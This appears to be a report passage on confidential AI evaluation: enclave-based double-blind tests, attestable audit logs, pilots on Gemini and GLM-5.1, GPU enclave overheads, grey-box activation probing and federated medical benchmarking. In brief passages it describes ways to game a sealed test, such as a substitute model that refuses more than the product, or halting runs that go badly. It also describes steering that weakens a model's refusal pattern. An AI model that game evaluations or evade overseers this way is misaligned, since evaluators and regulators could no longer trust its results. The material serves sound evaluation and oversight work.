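An AI evaluation is harder than the puzzle because both sides bring code as well as data, and neither wants to show all of it. The owner's inference code reveals the model's architecture, and the evaluator's grading code reveals what counts as a good answer.

The proposed solution is to let each party black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts can call only harmless functions. Programs are made of functions, which are made of smaller functions, and the smallest are too basic to be secret. Code that runs a neural network consists largely of calls to public libraries such as PyTorch and JAX, which add and multiply grids of numbers. The owner's secret is how those calls are arranged. Some functions, such as one that starts a network server, can send data out, so the parties draw up an allow-list of functions that can't reach the network, such as one that adds two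 grids. A tool called syft-restrict confirms that the hidden code calls nothing else. The evaluator can then approve code it can't read, knowing that the code can't leak the prompts.

The allow-list protects the owner less well. The evaluator's hidden code could steal the owner's secrets without a network connection, because the evaluator receives its output. For example, a grading script could write the weights into the results file. The paper therefore restricts the hidden code to functions that don't leak the owner's secrets, but it doesn't explain how to choose them. Limiting the results to a few numbers looks like a simpler safeguard.

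An allow-list also can't show that the hidden code behaves like the commercial product. An owner could use only harmless arithmetic to build a program that refuses more requests than the product does, and the tool would pass it.

### A double-blind test from start to finish

PySyft, OpenMined's open-source software, handles the submission and approval of code. The steps below follow Trask and colleagues' procedure for using it, with added details from a 2024 pilot that *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes more fully.

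1. The owner gathers the weights and inference code, and the evaluator gathers the prompts and grading code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. Either party rents a machine and starts an enclave on it with the agreed software.
3. Both parties request a signed report and check it.
4. Each party supplies a mock asset, such as a fake model or a fake set of prompts in the same format as the real one. The other party uses it to write and debug code. If the model works through a standard interface, the owner can simply name the interface and skip the mock.
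5. Each party submits its code, blacked out where necessary. In the 2024 pilot, the code came with rules on which assets it could use, who would get the output and how it would run.
6. Each party reviews the code and sends its decision to the enclave, which runs nothing until both have approved. A shared log in the 2024 pilot let both sides review every action.
7. The enclave runs the code on the real weights and prompts and releases the results to the agreed recipients.
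8. The enclave shuts down, and whatever remains in its memory is lost.

The two accounts differ on when the parties upload their real assets. In 2024, each party kept its assets on its own server until both had approved the code. In the later procedure, both parties upload them with the code, before the review. The enclave still won't use the assets without approval, but the earlier order seems safer because a party can reject the other's code before uploading any real assets.

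The parties choose, when they submit the code, whether one or both of them will receive the results. A model's answers often repeat much of the question, so an owner that received them in full could reconstruct many of the prompts. If only the owner received the results, it could hide a bad one. Giving the answers to the evaluator and a summary to the owner avoids both problems.

The party that starts the enclave pays for it and can turn the machine off, but can't look inside or change the code. The cloud company's administrators can generally shut the machine down too. As long as the results come out all at once, neither can tell whether a run is going well, so they can't easily stop only the runs that are going badly. If the enclave released scores topic by topic to both parties, an owner hosting the machine could shut it down after a bad start and blame a fault. An evaluator should therefore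 log every start and stop, and report the runs that didn't finish.

### A record that outsiders can check

The procedure so far satisfies the two parties, but a ministry reading the result would have to take their word for it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes how to publish evidence that anyone can check. The design has a Prepare step, an Audit step and then a step for live users, which this report covers later when it discusses carrying the result over to the deployed system.

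In this design, the evaluator shows its test code and prompts to a regulator for approval, but not to the model's owner. To protect the weights, the owner relies on the regulator's review and on a rule that the test code may output only one aggregated result. This could spare the two sides much negotiation, but the regulator needs staff who can read the code.

The Prepare step is optional. It exists because some enclaves are too small for a full model. The owner can shrink a model by quantising it, which means storing each weight with less precision, but outsiders would then have to take it on trust that the small model came from the large one. So the owner does the quantising inside an enclave:

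1. The enclave starts, creates a pair of keys and publishes a signed report containing the public key.
2. The owner checks the report, encrypts the full model $M$ and sends it in.
3. The enclave decrypts $M$, produces the quantised model $M_q$ and hashes both.
4. It returns $M_q$ to the owner in encrypted form, publishes a signed statement and shuts down.

The statement is

$$A_{M \to M_q} = \big(\{H(M),\, H(M_q)\},\ \mathrm{PCR},\ \sigma\big),$$

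where PCR, short for platform configuration registers, stands for the software measurements and $\sigma$ is the hardware's signature. From this, anyone can see that approved software turned a model with the hash $H(M)$ into one with the hash $H(M_q)$. Schnabl and colleagues say that the owner can use the statement to convince others that a test of $M_q$ is a valid approximation for $M$. I would read it more narrowly. It proves where $M_q$ came from, but someone still has to measure how closely the two models behave.

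For the Audit step, the owner and the evaluator check a fresh enclave. The owner sends in the encrypted $M_q$, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted audit code $AC$ and audit dataset $AD$. The enclave runs them in a sandbox, a closed-off area inside the enclave, so that malicious code hidden in the model or the test can't interfere with the hashing and signing. The audit code outputs a single result $R$, such as the share of prompts that the model refused. The enclave then signs a second statement,

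$$A_{M_q,\,AC,\,AD \to R} = \big(\{H(M_q),\, H(AC),\, H(AD),\, H(R)\},\ \mathrm{PCR},\ \sigma\big).$$

Both statements go into a transparency log, a public register of such records. Together they tie the following items to one another:

| Item in the record | What it pins down |
|---|---|
| Hash of the full model | The model that the owner started from |
| Hash of the quantised model | The version tested; it appears in both statements and links them |
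| Hash of the audit code | The scoring method |
| Hash of the dataset | The exact prompts, without revealing them |
| Hash of the result | The score, so that nobody can alter it later |
| Software measurements | The enclave software that did the work |

The record is especially useful for comparisons. If two models have results with the same code and dataset hashes, they took the same test, even though the public has never seen it. A log could also discourage selective reporting. If the enclave software posts every result automatically, an owner who tests 27 variants leaves 27 entries, although an operator could still cut the connection before an entry goes out. The record can't show whether the test was any good, because any dataset can be hashed, including a list of trivial prompts.

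An evaluator could repeat the audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so readers could choose which manufacturer's signature to trust. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that each added platform also holds the weights and prompts, so breaking any one enclave is enough to leak them.

The team built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which lack GPUs, and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on a quantised version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The prototype is evidence that the mechanism works, but because the benchmarks and Llama's weights are public, it doesn't show whether two wary organisations would agree to use it.

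### The pilots

The 2024 pilot involved two organisations, but they used stand-ins for their confidential model and data. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, and the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. OpenMined provided the software. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

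Each organisation set up its own server to hold its real asset and the mock version, and had to change its firewall rules so the server could reach the enclave. The researcher who started the test received the results. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's services checked the signed reports. In principle anyone could run such a service, but the parties have to trust whoever runs it.

Writing, reviewing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on a single call. Moving the assets into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. Trask and colleagues attribute this wait mostly to immature software.

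The 28 minutes is best read as a lower limit on the human work, because nobody had real secrets to protect and the researcher could see GPT-2's architecture, so there was no hidden code to argue about. The team also listed the time each organisation needed to get internal approvals as something to assess, but gave no figure for it.

Google DeepMind's 2026 pilot used real secrets on both sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on Google's cloud, using an Intel processor that encrypts its own memory and one H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google streamed the weights into the enclave as the enclave started. Google's serving software then ran the model and communicated through a Unix domain socket, which connects programs on the same machine without using the network.

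The first evaluator was the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. Their topics included weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Outside suppliers wrote them under strict confidentiality terms, and MLCommons didn't share them widely even with the working groups that had defined the hazards.

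AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. This was simpler than the full procedure because AVERI had no secret grading code to put in the enclave and Google had none to approve. But full answers left the enclave instead of a single score. This should have done Google little harm, since any customer of the model also gets full answers.

Trask and colleagues publish neither scores nor run times. More details come from AVERI's pilot report, by Carly Tryens, as summarised in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. It published no safety score, so the public has learned that such a test is possible but nothing about how safe Gemini is. Brundage said that AVERI took no payment for the work, although it accepts free API credits from Google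 DeepMind and other developers.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the same model on its own prompts. The published accounts give few details of that run beyond what the institute was testing for. AVERI's test fell short of the full design in an important way, because Google couldn't rewrite all of its inference code to fit the allow-list. Some of the code therefore stayed hidden without being checked against the list, which AVERI knew and accepted.

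*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a separate project with a much larger model. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs, and recorded the model's activations with open-source software from the UK's AI Security Institute. As in the other pilots, the evaluator and owner agree on the computation, but some of the model's internal signals can also leave the enclave, so the design restricts and monitors what comes out. McCann-Sayles and Verma write for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave service Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in the result.

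### Where the time goes

Both OpenMined pilots suggest that human coordination takes the most time. In 2024, nearly all of the measured time was spent agreeing on what to run. After the Gemini pilot, Trask and colleagues again name human coordination as the main bottleneck, specifically legal agreements and code review. They give no timings for the Gemini pilot, so this second finding is the participants' judgement, and OpenMined worked on both pilots. It is still easy to believe, because Google's security, legal and engineering staff all took part in the Gemini pilot, according to OpenMined, and some of the code was still not inspected.

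The 4% figure won't hold for larger tests. Running five rows through GPT-2 is about the smallest job possible, and generating thousands of long answers from a large model might take hours. But reaching an agreement takes hardly any more work for a larger test, because the same contract and code review can cover five prompts or 5,000. An evaluator who sets up an enclave should therefore run a large test.

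Repeating a test should take less time than running it the first time. A hash identifies code exactly, so an owner who approved a grading script in June can recognise the same script in December by comparing hashes. An evaluator can save more time by using a standard interface, keeping as little code secret as possible, and deciding the format of the results before anyone writes code.

Participants in the 2024 pilot said the process showed them too much technical detail, and asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser. The 2026 paper adopts this as its long-run goal. People can rely on the lock without reading certificates because browser makers and certificate authorities check them for them. The goal is demanding because enclave tests would need similar organisations, trusted by both evaluators and developers, to review the software and publish the approved hashes.

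Developers may have to do part of this work anyway. A report by the research organisation RAND, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, strongly recommends using enclaves that run code audited and signed in advance to protect the weights of dangerous models from the most capable thieves. A developer that followed this advice would already have much of what an outside test needs. Lawyers would still need to agree terms, and someone would still have to read the evaluator's code.

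## What an enclave test loses in speed, precision and depth of access

An enclave can make a test slower or less accurate. Encryption adds time, which the evaluator can budget for, but it should not change the model's answers because the model still does the same arithmetic on the same numbers. Fitting the model into the enclave is riskier. The owner may have to store the weights less precisely or skip long prompts, and either can change the score, which may then be wrong.

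### A model squeezed into a small enclave

Both kinds of loss appear in the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues. It had no GPU, so the team ran Llama 3.1 on CPU cores, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. For comparison, they ran the same 500 prompts per benchmark on machines without an enclave.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
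|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

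Each token cost 2.2 times as much in the enclave as on the same number of cores without it. Without the enclave, a token on those cores cost 21.7 times as much as on the GPU, so a token in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as on the GPU (2.2 × 21.7). The paper's conclusion gives 21.7 as the prototype's cost relative to a GPU, but that figure leaves out the enclave.

Very little of this comes from encryption. The enclave generated tokens only 10% more slowly than the same cores did without it. The rest of the factor of 2.2 comes from renting a machine twice the size, which the team needed because some cores have to stay outside the enclave. The factor of 21.7 comes from running a language model without a GPU. At the enclave's speed, 500 answers of 256 tokens would take about 19 hours, compared with 11 minutes on the GPU.

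For accuracy, the first thing to check is how much of the difference could be chance. With 500 questions, the standard error of the enclave's score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.514 \times 0.486}{500}} \approx 0.022,$$

or 2.2 percentage points. The enclave scored 1.2 points below the same cores without it, well within that noise, and the eight-core run scored lowest of all with no enclave involved. The enclave itself therefore had no detectable effect. The GPU run scored 7.5 points above the enclave, more than twice the standard error of the difference between them, so chance is a less likely explanation.

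Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the GPU run's higher precision and longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The GPU run also used different serving software. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, increasing precision from 4 to 8 bits raised accuracy from 56.2% to 57.5% and the summary score from 0.488 to 0.49. Precision therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap, unless most of the loss occurs between 8 and 16 bits.

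Part of the gap between the GPU run's 58.9% accuracy and the enclave's 51.4% may come from how answers were graded. In the 51.4% figure, answers that the grading software couldn't read count as wrong. Without them, the enclave's accuracy was 57.4%, so about one answer in ten was unreadable. The paper also gives a second accuracy figure for the GPU run, 54.6%, without clearly explaining how it differs from the first. If the lower figure also counts unreadable answers as wrong, the like-for-like gap is about three points, which could be due to chance.

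An evaluator who received only "51.4%" from a sealed run could not discover any of this. The results should therefore include how many answers were unreadable and how many prompts were skipped. The prototype skipped every prompt that was too long for its context window, which was 4,096 tokens on two of the benchmarks and 8,192 on the third. In a safety test, that rule would remove, without notice, attacks that hide a harmful request in a long document.

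The toxicity test was too small to prove much. The enclave run produced 12 toxic answers and the GPU run 13. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that even aggressive compression may barely affect toxicity, since their 2-, 4- and 8-bit models gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers out of 500. But a test with separate samples would need roughly 3,800 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in toxic answers from 2% to 3%.

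The best precision for a test is the one customers get, so if a company already serves an 8-bit version, testing the 16-bit original would be a mistake. If the enclave can hold only a smaller version than the product, the owner can run both versions on a public benchmark outside the enclave, and the evaluator can compare their individual answers as well as their total scores.

### What a GPU enclave costs

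GPU enclaves remove most of the need to shrink the model. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold 30 billion weights at 16 bits each, with 20 gigabytes to spare. In the Gemini pilot, Google loaded weights that Trask and colleagues describe as uncompressed, so the test presumably avoided the loss that comes from shrinking a model.

Schnabl and colleagues expected in 2025 that a production version on GPUs might reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements are far lower, though inconsistent with one another. Trask and colleagues put the overhead of their own set-up at under 5%, but took the figure from a 2023 blog post by the GPU's maker.

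Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested the same type of Google machine as the pilot used. With requests arriving at a steady rate, confidential mode cut total output by 15.0% for a model with 7 billion weights and by 17.5% for one with 30 billion. (The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides the difference by the slower speed.) The first token of an answer took 22% longer to arrive for the smaller model and 28% longer for the larger one. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests, so a machine that handles light traffic well may reach its limit sooner than expected. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15–25% extra capacity. They ran the tests with Secure Boot turned off, so the software that starts the machine was not checked.

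For the refusal test with 1,000 prompts, even the larger loss of speed would be barely noticeable. At the speeds measured for the 30-billion-weight model, 1,000 answers of 200 tokens would take about four minutes in the enclave, 43 seconds longer than outside it. As in the 2024 pilot, agreeing on the test would take far longer than running it.

NVIDIA's own figures show performance losses of 1.0% to 7.5% for a model with 397 billion weights on its newer Blackwell chips. Its headline claim of "up to 98%" of normal performance describes the better results. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found losses of about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% without it. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but probably have a stake in the result.

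Three other studies used small Llama models on single previous-generation GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) and *OpenPcc* (2026) found small losses, but *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) found large ones.

| Measured by | GPU | Model size | Reported throughput cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | 7 billion | Under 10% |
| *OpenPcc* | One H100 | 8 billion | 3.8% (median) |
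| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 7 and 30 billion | 15.0% and 17.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 8 billion | 62.8% for one request at a time, 35.0% for 64 |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, standard software | 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four and eight B200s, tuned software | 229 billion | About 1.5% and 3% |
| NVIDIA (the maker) | B300 system | 397 billion | 1.0–7.5% |

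The figures were not all measured the same way, so small differences between rows aren't meaningful. But a model of about the same size lost less than 4% in one study and more than 35% in another, on closely related chips. A single number for "the enclave overhead" leaves out whatever caused that difference.

### Why the processor's link to the GPU is the bottleneck

A GPU does the arithmetic, but the main processor sends it instructions. In confidential mode, the model still runs at close to full speed once the weights and the prompt are in the GPU's memory. The delay comes from the connection between the two chips, because they have to encrypt everything they send across it.

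Asad and Grunseid measured the cost of a single instruction. Sending one to the GPU took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, about 12 microseconds more. If the processor sends $N$ instructions to produce the next token, the added time is therefore roughly

$$N \times 12\ \mu\text{s}.$$

The next test used a small program that imitates a language model and sends about 181 instructions per step. Confidential mode lengthened each step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, about 2.4 times as long. The formula accounts for only 2.2 of the extra 3.7 milliseconds, which fits the advice to treat 12 microseconds per instruction as a minimum. On a machine with eight GPUs, the added time per instruction rose to about 31 microseconds.

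Software can avoid most of this by recording the whole sequence of instructions once, as a CUDA graph, and having the GPU replay it. With every instruction recorded, confidential mode slowed the same program by only 4%. But real serving software often records the sequence in pieces. In a test of vLLM, a widely used serving program, about 185 separate instructions remained per step, and output fell by a third with eight requests running together.

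The other large loss comes from copying each new token from the GPU back to the CPU. Serving software normally hides this delay by starting the next step before the copy finishes. Confidential mode forces the software to wait, leaving the GPU idle between steps, which caused the 34–39% loss on the single B200. A patch that moves the copying to a separate worker cut the loss to under 1% in most tests of another model. An evaluator who sees a 35% slowdown should therefore check the serving software before attributing the loss to the hardware.

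Running many prompts together also helps, because they share the delay at each step. Evaluators with a fixed list of questions can do this easily, since nobody is waiting for an individual answer. Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode (Asad and Grunseid measured 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6), but it happens only once, and filling an 80-gigabyte GPU at that speed would take about 23 seconds. *Confidential LLM Inference* mentions two technologies in development, Intel's TDX Connect and AMD's SEV IO, that should make these transfers faster.

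Confidential mode might still change a few answers. It blocks one feature that GPUs use to share data, and it restricts the high-resolution timers that software uses to choose the fastest routine for a calculation. The software may then add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and can occasionally make the model output a different word. The effect should be small and easy to check by running a public benchmark in both modes.

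### Models that need several GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that enclaves couldn't span more than one GPU. Blackwell systems now support enclaves of up to eight GPUs and encrypt the traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between them. Eight B200s have about 1,460 gigabytes of usable memory. A model with a trillion weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, which leaves room for its working data. At 16 bits it would need 2,000 gigabytes and wouldn't fit.

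The overhead depends on how the owner divides the model across GPUs. In tensor parallelism, each GPU holds a slice of every layer, and the GPUs must repeatedly combine their partial results. Encryption reduced NVLink's speed by 11–18% in most of Asad and Grunseid's direct transfers and made short messages take four times as long. For a test with long prompts, the owner can instead place whole components on different GPUs. At 32,000 tokens of input, a model divided this way lost about 2%, while one that used tensor parallelism lost 14.5%. These were different models, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

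Speed falls proportionally more when answers are short. With prompts of 1,024 tokens on eight GPUs, the loss was 14% when the model wrote 256 tokens and only a few per cent when it wrote 2,048. Processing the prompt produces a burst of traffic between the GPUs, and the resulting delay is a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. Refusals and multiple-choice answers are short, so the loss will be at the high end for many safety tests.

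A model too large for eight GPUs needs several machines, and Trask and colleagues name this as their next milestone. The machines would have to encrypt the connections between them and check each other's attestations before sending any data. One altered machine could be enough to expose the test, since research cited in *OpenPcc* shows that the intermediate data a server stores while answering can reveal the prompt. Asad and Grunseid expect traffic between machines to be harder to handle in confidential mode, but they didn't measure it.

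Renting more machines also exposes information about the model, because an evaluator can estimate the size of the weights from the number of GPUs needed. McCann-Sayles and Verma note that developers can regard even that size as highly sensitive. An owner may prefer to offer a smaller model from the same family. The Gemini pilot tested a "Lite" model on one GPU, and its results are weak evidence of how a larger Gemini model would behave.

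### Tests that fit badly

The sealed environment rules out more tests than the loss of speed does. The clearest case is an AI agent that browses the web, because every page request leaves the enclave and could carry part of a prompt or of the weights in its URL. Allowing only approved websites reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since those sites still receive the requests. The evaluator can put copies of the websites and tools inside the enclave, but the test then has the same problems as any other replica test.

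Benchmarks that use another AI model as a judge have a similar problem. If the judge is available only through an API, its owner sees the prompts and the answers. AVERI's staff graded the Gemini answers themselves, which works for a small test but not for 50,000 answers. For larger tests, the parties can load a judge with public weights into the enclave. A judge with 8 billion weights takes 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, a fifth of an H100's memory. A small judge will make more mistakes than a large one, so the evaluator should hand-grade a random sample to estimate its error rate. If the tested model's owner allows full answers to leave the enclave, the evaluator can run a larger judge on its own computers.

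Long red-teaming sessions, in which people spend days trying to get round a model's safeguards, are possible but awkward. The GPU stands idle while the tester thinks, and encryption slows the model most in single conversations. The security checks add little delay. In *OpenPcc*, a full attestation took about two seconds and covered every message for at least the next five minutes. The owner also can't watch for misuse, such as a tester collecting thousands of answers to train an imitation model, so it will probably want to limit the number of messages. It is cheaper to develop attacks on a model with public weights and then run the best ones in the enclave as a fixed list, but this would miss attacks that work only on the secret model.

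The owner can easily leave the production filters out of the enclave by accident. A commercial chatbot may have a classifier that screens requests, hidden instructions for the model, and another classifier that screens answers. To test the chatbot, the owner has to load all of these and connect them as the live service does, which gives the evaluator more code to approve. Some protections can't be included. For instance, a company may suspend an account after repeated harmful requests, but an enclave that starts with empty memory has no account history. The evaluator should list which filters were in the enclave.

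### Looking inside the model

The tests so far need only the model's answers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators must also examine a model's internals to find risks that its answers may not reveal. A model might, for example, retain dangerous knowledge that its developer tried to remove. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) predicts that access to internals will become more important as evaluators reach the limits of questioning.

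An enclave could offer a middle way by letting the evaluator measure the internals without taking away the weights. Pour Demain, where Tlaie works, has proposed such a design. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, it allows four operations:

- **Capturing activations:** recording them as the model reads a prompt.
- **Steering:** adding a chosen pattern to the activations to see how the answer changes. An evaluator might weaken a pattern linked to refusing, then check whether the model can do something it had claimed it couldn't.
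- **Tracking experts:** some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and the evaluator can record which ones.
- **Input gradients:** calculating which parts of a prompt affected the answer most.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a similar architecture and calls the set of permitted operations an Evaluation Instrumentation Interface. The evaluator's code requests a measurement through this interface, which returns the signal without revealing the weights. A second layer controls what may leave the enclave. According to the paper, the enclave hardware is ready for production, but developers still need to build and test the interface.

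A simple test shows how the pieces would work together. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. The evaluator brings 2,000 labelled statements, and the enclave records the activation vector $h$ for each. A short program then learns a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score

$$s = w \cdot h + b$$

is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Researchers call this a probe. The program checks the probe on statements it didn't use for learning, and only the accuracy has to leave the enclave. High accuracy would show that the information is present in the activations, though not that the model uses it when it answers.

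Pour Demain tried part of this in its test of GLM-5.1. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode added 33–38% to the running time when the software was capturing activations. In their detailed results, only the lower figure, 33.4%, is for GLM-5.1, and the 38.3% seems to be for another model. When GLM-5.1 ran without the capture software and with recorded instructions, confidential mode slowed it by 6.7%.

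Nearly all of the difference comes from losing the recorded instructions. The capture software, vllm-lens, runs a short piece of code as each layer finishes, and a recording skips that code. The software therefore turns recording off, and the processor goes back to sending instructions one at a time over the encrypted link. McCann-Sayles and Verma checked this by turning recording off without capturing anything:

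| Set-up (apparently the second model) | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode | Added by confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded instructions | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| No recording | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| No recording, capturing activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The larger slowdown is in the first column, although the published explanation concentrates on the last. Turning off recording made the model take about 3.6 times as long to run, before any encryption. Capturing activations inside the enclave took nearly five times as long as running the model normally outside it, and encryption caused only a modest part of that delay. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off recording only for the layers under study, so an evaluator who needs one layer out of 80 could avoid most of the slowdown.

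The trial shows that existing tools can run on a very large model inside an enclave. It is weaker evidence that a developer would agree to such a test, because the account mentions no owner negotiating over what could leave the enclave. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise reports that researchers agree secure infrastructure can support deeper access, but that less has been put in place than is possible.

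### How much information to let out

An owner who permits grey-box testing has to decide what the evaluator may take away. The obvious rule is a limit on the amount of data, which the two sides can work out in advance. Suppose the model's activation vectors have 6,144 numbers of 16 bits each, and the model has 80 layers. (Both sizes are assumptions for the example.) One vector then takes up

$$6{,}144 \times 16 = 98{,}304\ \text{bits},$$

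or about 12 kilobytes.

| What leaves the enclave | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 bit |
| Number of refusals out of 1,000 | 10 bits |
| A separate verdict on each of 1,000 prompts | 125 bytes |
| One written answer of 200 tokens | 800 bytes |
| One activation vector | 12 kilobytes |
| Vectors from all 80 layers for one token | 1 megabyte |
| The same for 1,000 answers of 200 tokens | 197 gigabytes |

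A limit of 10 megabytes per test would allow every result in the table except the last. It would also prevent anyone from simply copying the model. At 8 bits per weight, GLM-5.1 takes up 744 gigabytes, so extracting it would take more than 74,000 tests.

But some valuable secrets are tiny. The number of layers fits in a single byte. The size of an activation file reveals the model's width even if nobody reads the contents. If the file is 12,288 bytes and each number takes two bytes, the width is 6,144. Even pass/fail results can leak secrets if the evaluator chooses what they mean. For example, "pass" could mean that the model has more than 64 experts, and 20 such yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility from a million.

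Each written answer also reveals a little about the model, and a competitor can use enough of them to train an imitation. Limits on each test fail if the evaluator can keep ordering new tests, or if two evaluators combine their results. The owner therefore has to control the size of the output and which calculations produce it, and track the total released across tests.

For the probe, the parties could agree that the enclave will release one accuracy figure per layer, rounded to the nearest percentage point and based on at least 500 statements. The approved code would calculate the figures and delete the activations. If the evaluator needs individual results, the enclave could release the score $s$ for each statement, which takes 16 bits instead of 98,304. The owner would still want to approve how the code chooses $w$, since a different choice could make the scores measure something secret.

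Someone also has to check the output, and the owner's staff are a poor choice. They could learn about the evaluator's prompts from the activations and might be tempted to block an embarrassing result. It is safer for the two sides to agree on the rules before the run and let software inside the enclave apply them. If borderline cases need human review, a third party that both sides trust could do it, and the evaluator should report how many outputs the reviewer held back.

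An enclave that releases only approved totals suits an evaluator who already knows what to measure, but it slows exploratory work because every new idea needs another round of approval. Research on a model's internals is often exploratory. A researcher looks through the activations, notices something odd and designs the next test around it. The evaluator can explore first on a model with public weights, then bring the finished procedure to the enclave. Any probe still has to be retrained on the secret model's activations, since a direction that means "true" in one model may mean nothing in another.

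## Testing where the data sits: federated evaluation and clean rooms

Some hospitals can't send even encrypted scans to an enclave in someone else's cloud, but they can take part in a federated evaluation, which brings the model to them. The name comes from federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. A test needs to release much less information than training, because it can send out a few scores once instead of repeated updates to the model's weights. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023) add in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* that the test can run without a network connection, so the hospital can more easily establish what information left.

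### How a federated evaluation runs

Take the developer who advertises a model as finding 90% of the cancers in chest scans, and the evaluator who wants to check this at five hospitals. On MedPerf, the test would go roughly as follows:

1. A committee, which can include regulators, doctors and patients' representatives, agrees on the task and the metric. It decides which patients count, how doctors should label the scans and how to score the model. Here it should set a limit on false alarms too, since a model that flags every scan finds every cancer.
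2. The committee and the developer package their code in containers. A container bundles a program with everything it needs, so that it runs the same way on different computers. One container prepares the data, another holds the model, and a third computes the score. The committee also supplies a working example with synthetic or anonymised scans for debugging.
3. Each hospital labels its scans and runs the preparation container, which converts them to a common format, checks for corrupted files and computes summary statistics.
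4. Each hospital reviews the model, approves it and runs it on its own machines. The scoring container compares the predictions with the labels.
5. Each hospital looks at its results file and decides whether to upload it. The scans stay where they are.
6. The evaluator combines the scores.

MedPerf's central server records where to get each container, how to verify it, and which models have run on which datasets, but it stores no scans or code.

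Legal work can take longer than any of these steps. Karargyris and colleagues write that a hospital's data-sharing agreement often takes several months or more. They hope to shorten this with standard terms that every participant signs, including a ban on reverse-engineering the model. The parties also have less to negotiate because the scans never move.

### How much scores varied between hospitals

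The Federated Tumor Segmentation challenge tested this procedure on a large scale in 2022. In *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, Zenk, Baid and colleagues (2025) report how 41 models performed at 32 institutions on six continents. Each model outlined brain tumours and their parts on MRI scans. Only five of the models were entered in this part of the challenge, and the other 36 came from an earlier contest that used the same training images.

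The main metric was the Dice score, which measures how far two outlines overlap. If $A$ is the set of points that the model marks as tumour and $B$ is the set that the doctor marks, then

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}.$$

If two outlines each mark 100 points and share 80 of them, the score is 0.8. When two experts outline the same tumour, their outlines score about 0.83 against each other.

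The top-ranked model had a median score above 0.9 at most institutions. It scored clearly lower at several others, and it failed on individual scans even at hospitals that had supplied training data. The best models scored close together at any one institution, but scores varied much more between institutions. A hospital choosing among the top models would therefore learn much more from testing them on its own patients' scans than from the overall ranking.

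Setting up the software took several weeks. The organisers tried it at a few sites first, then had every site run a reference model on sample cases and on its own data. They fixed problems remotely through log files, emails and video calls. Zenk and colleagues name communication as a primary bottleneck, as it was in the enclave pilots. Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on one GPU, or about 75 seconds per model per patient.

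Some hospitals' GPUs couldn't run some of the older models. Five institutions completed only part of the test, and the organisers left four out of the ranking. If hospitals with old computers also tend to have old scanners, gaps like these could remove some of the hardest cases.

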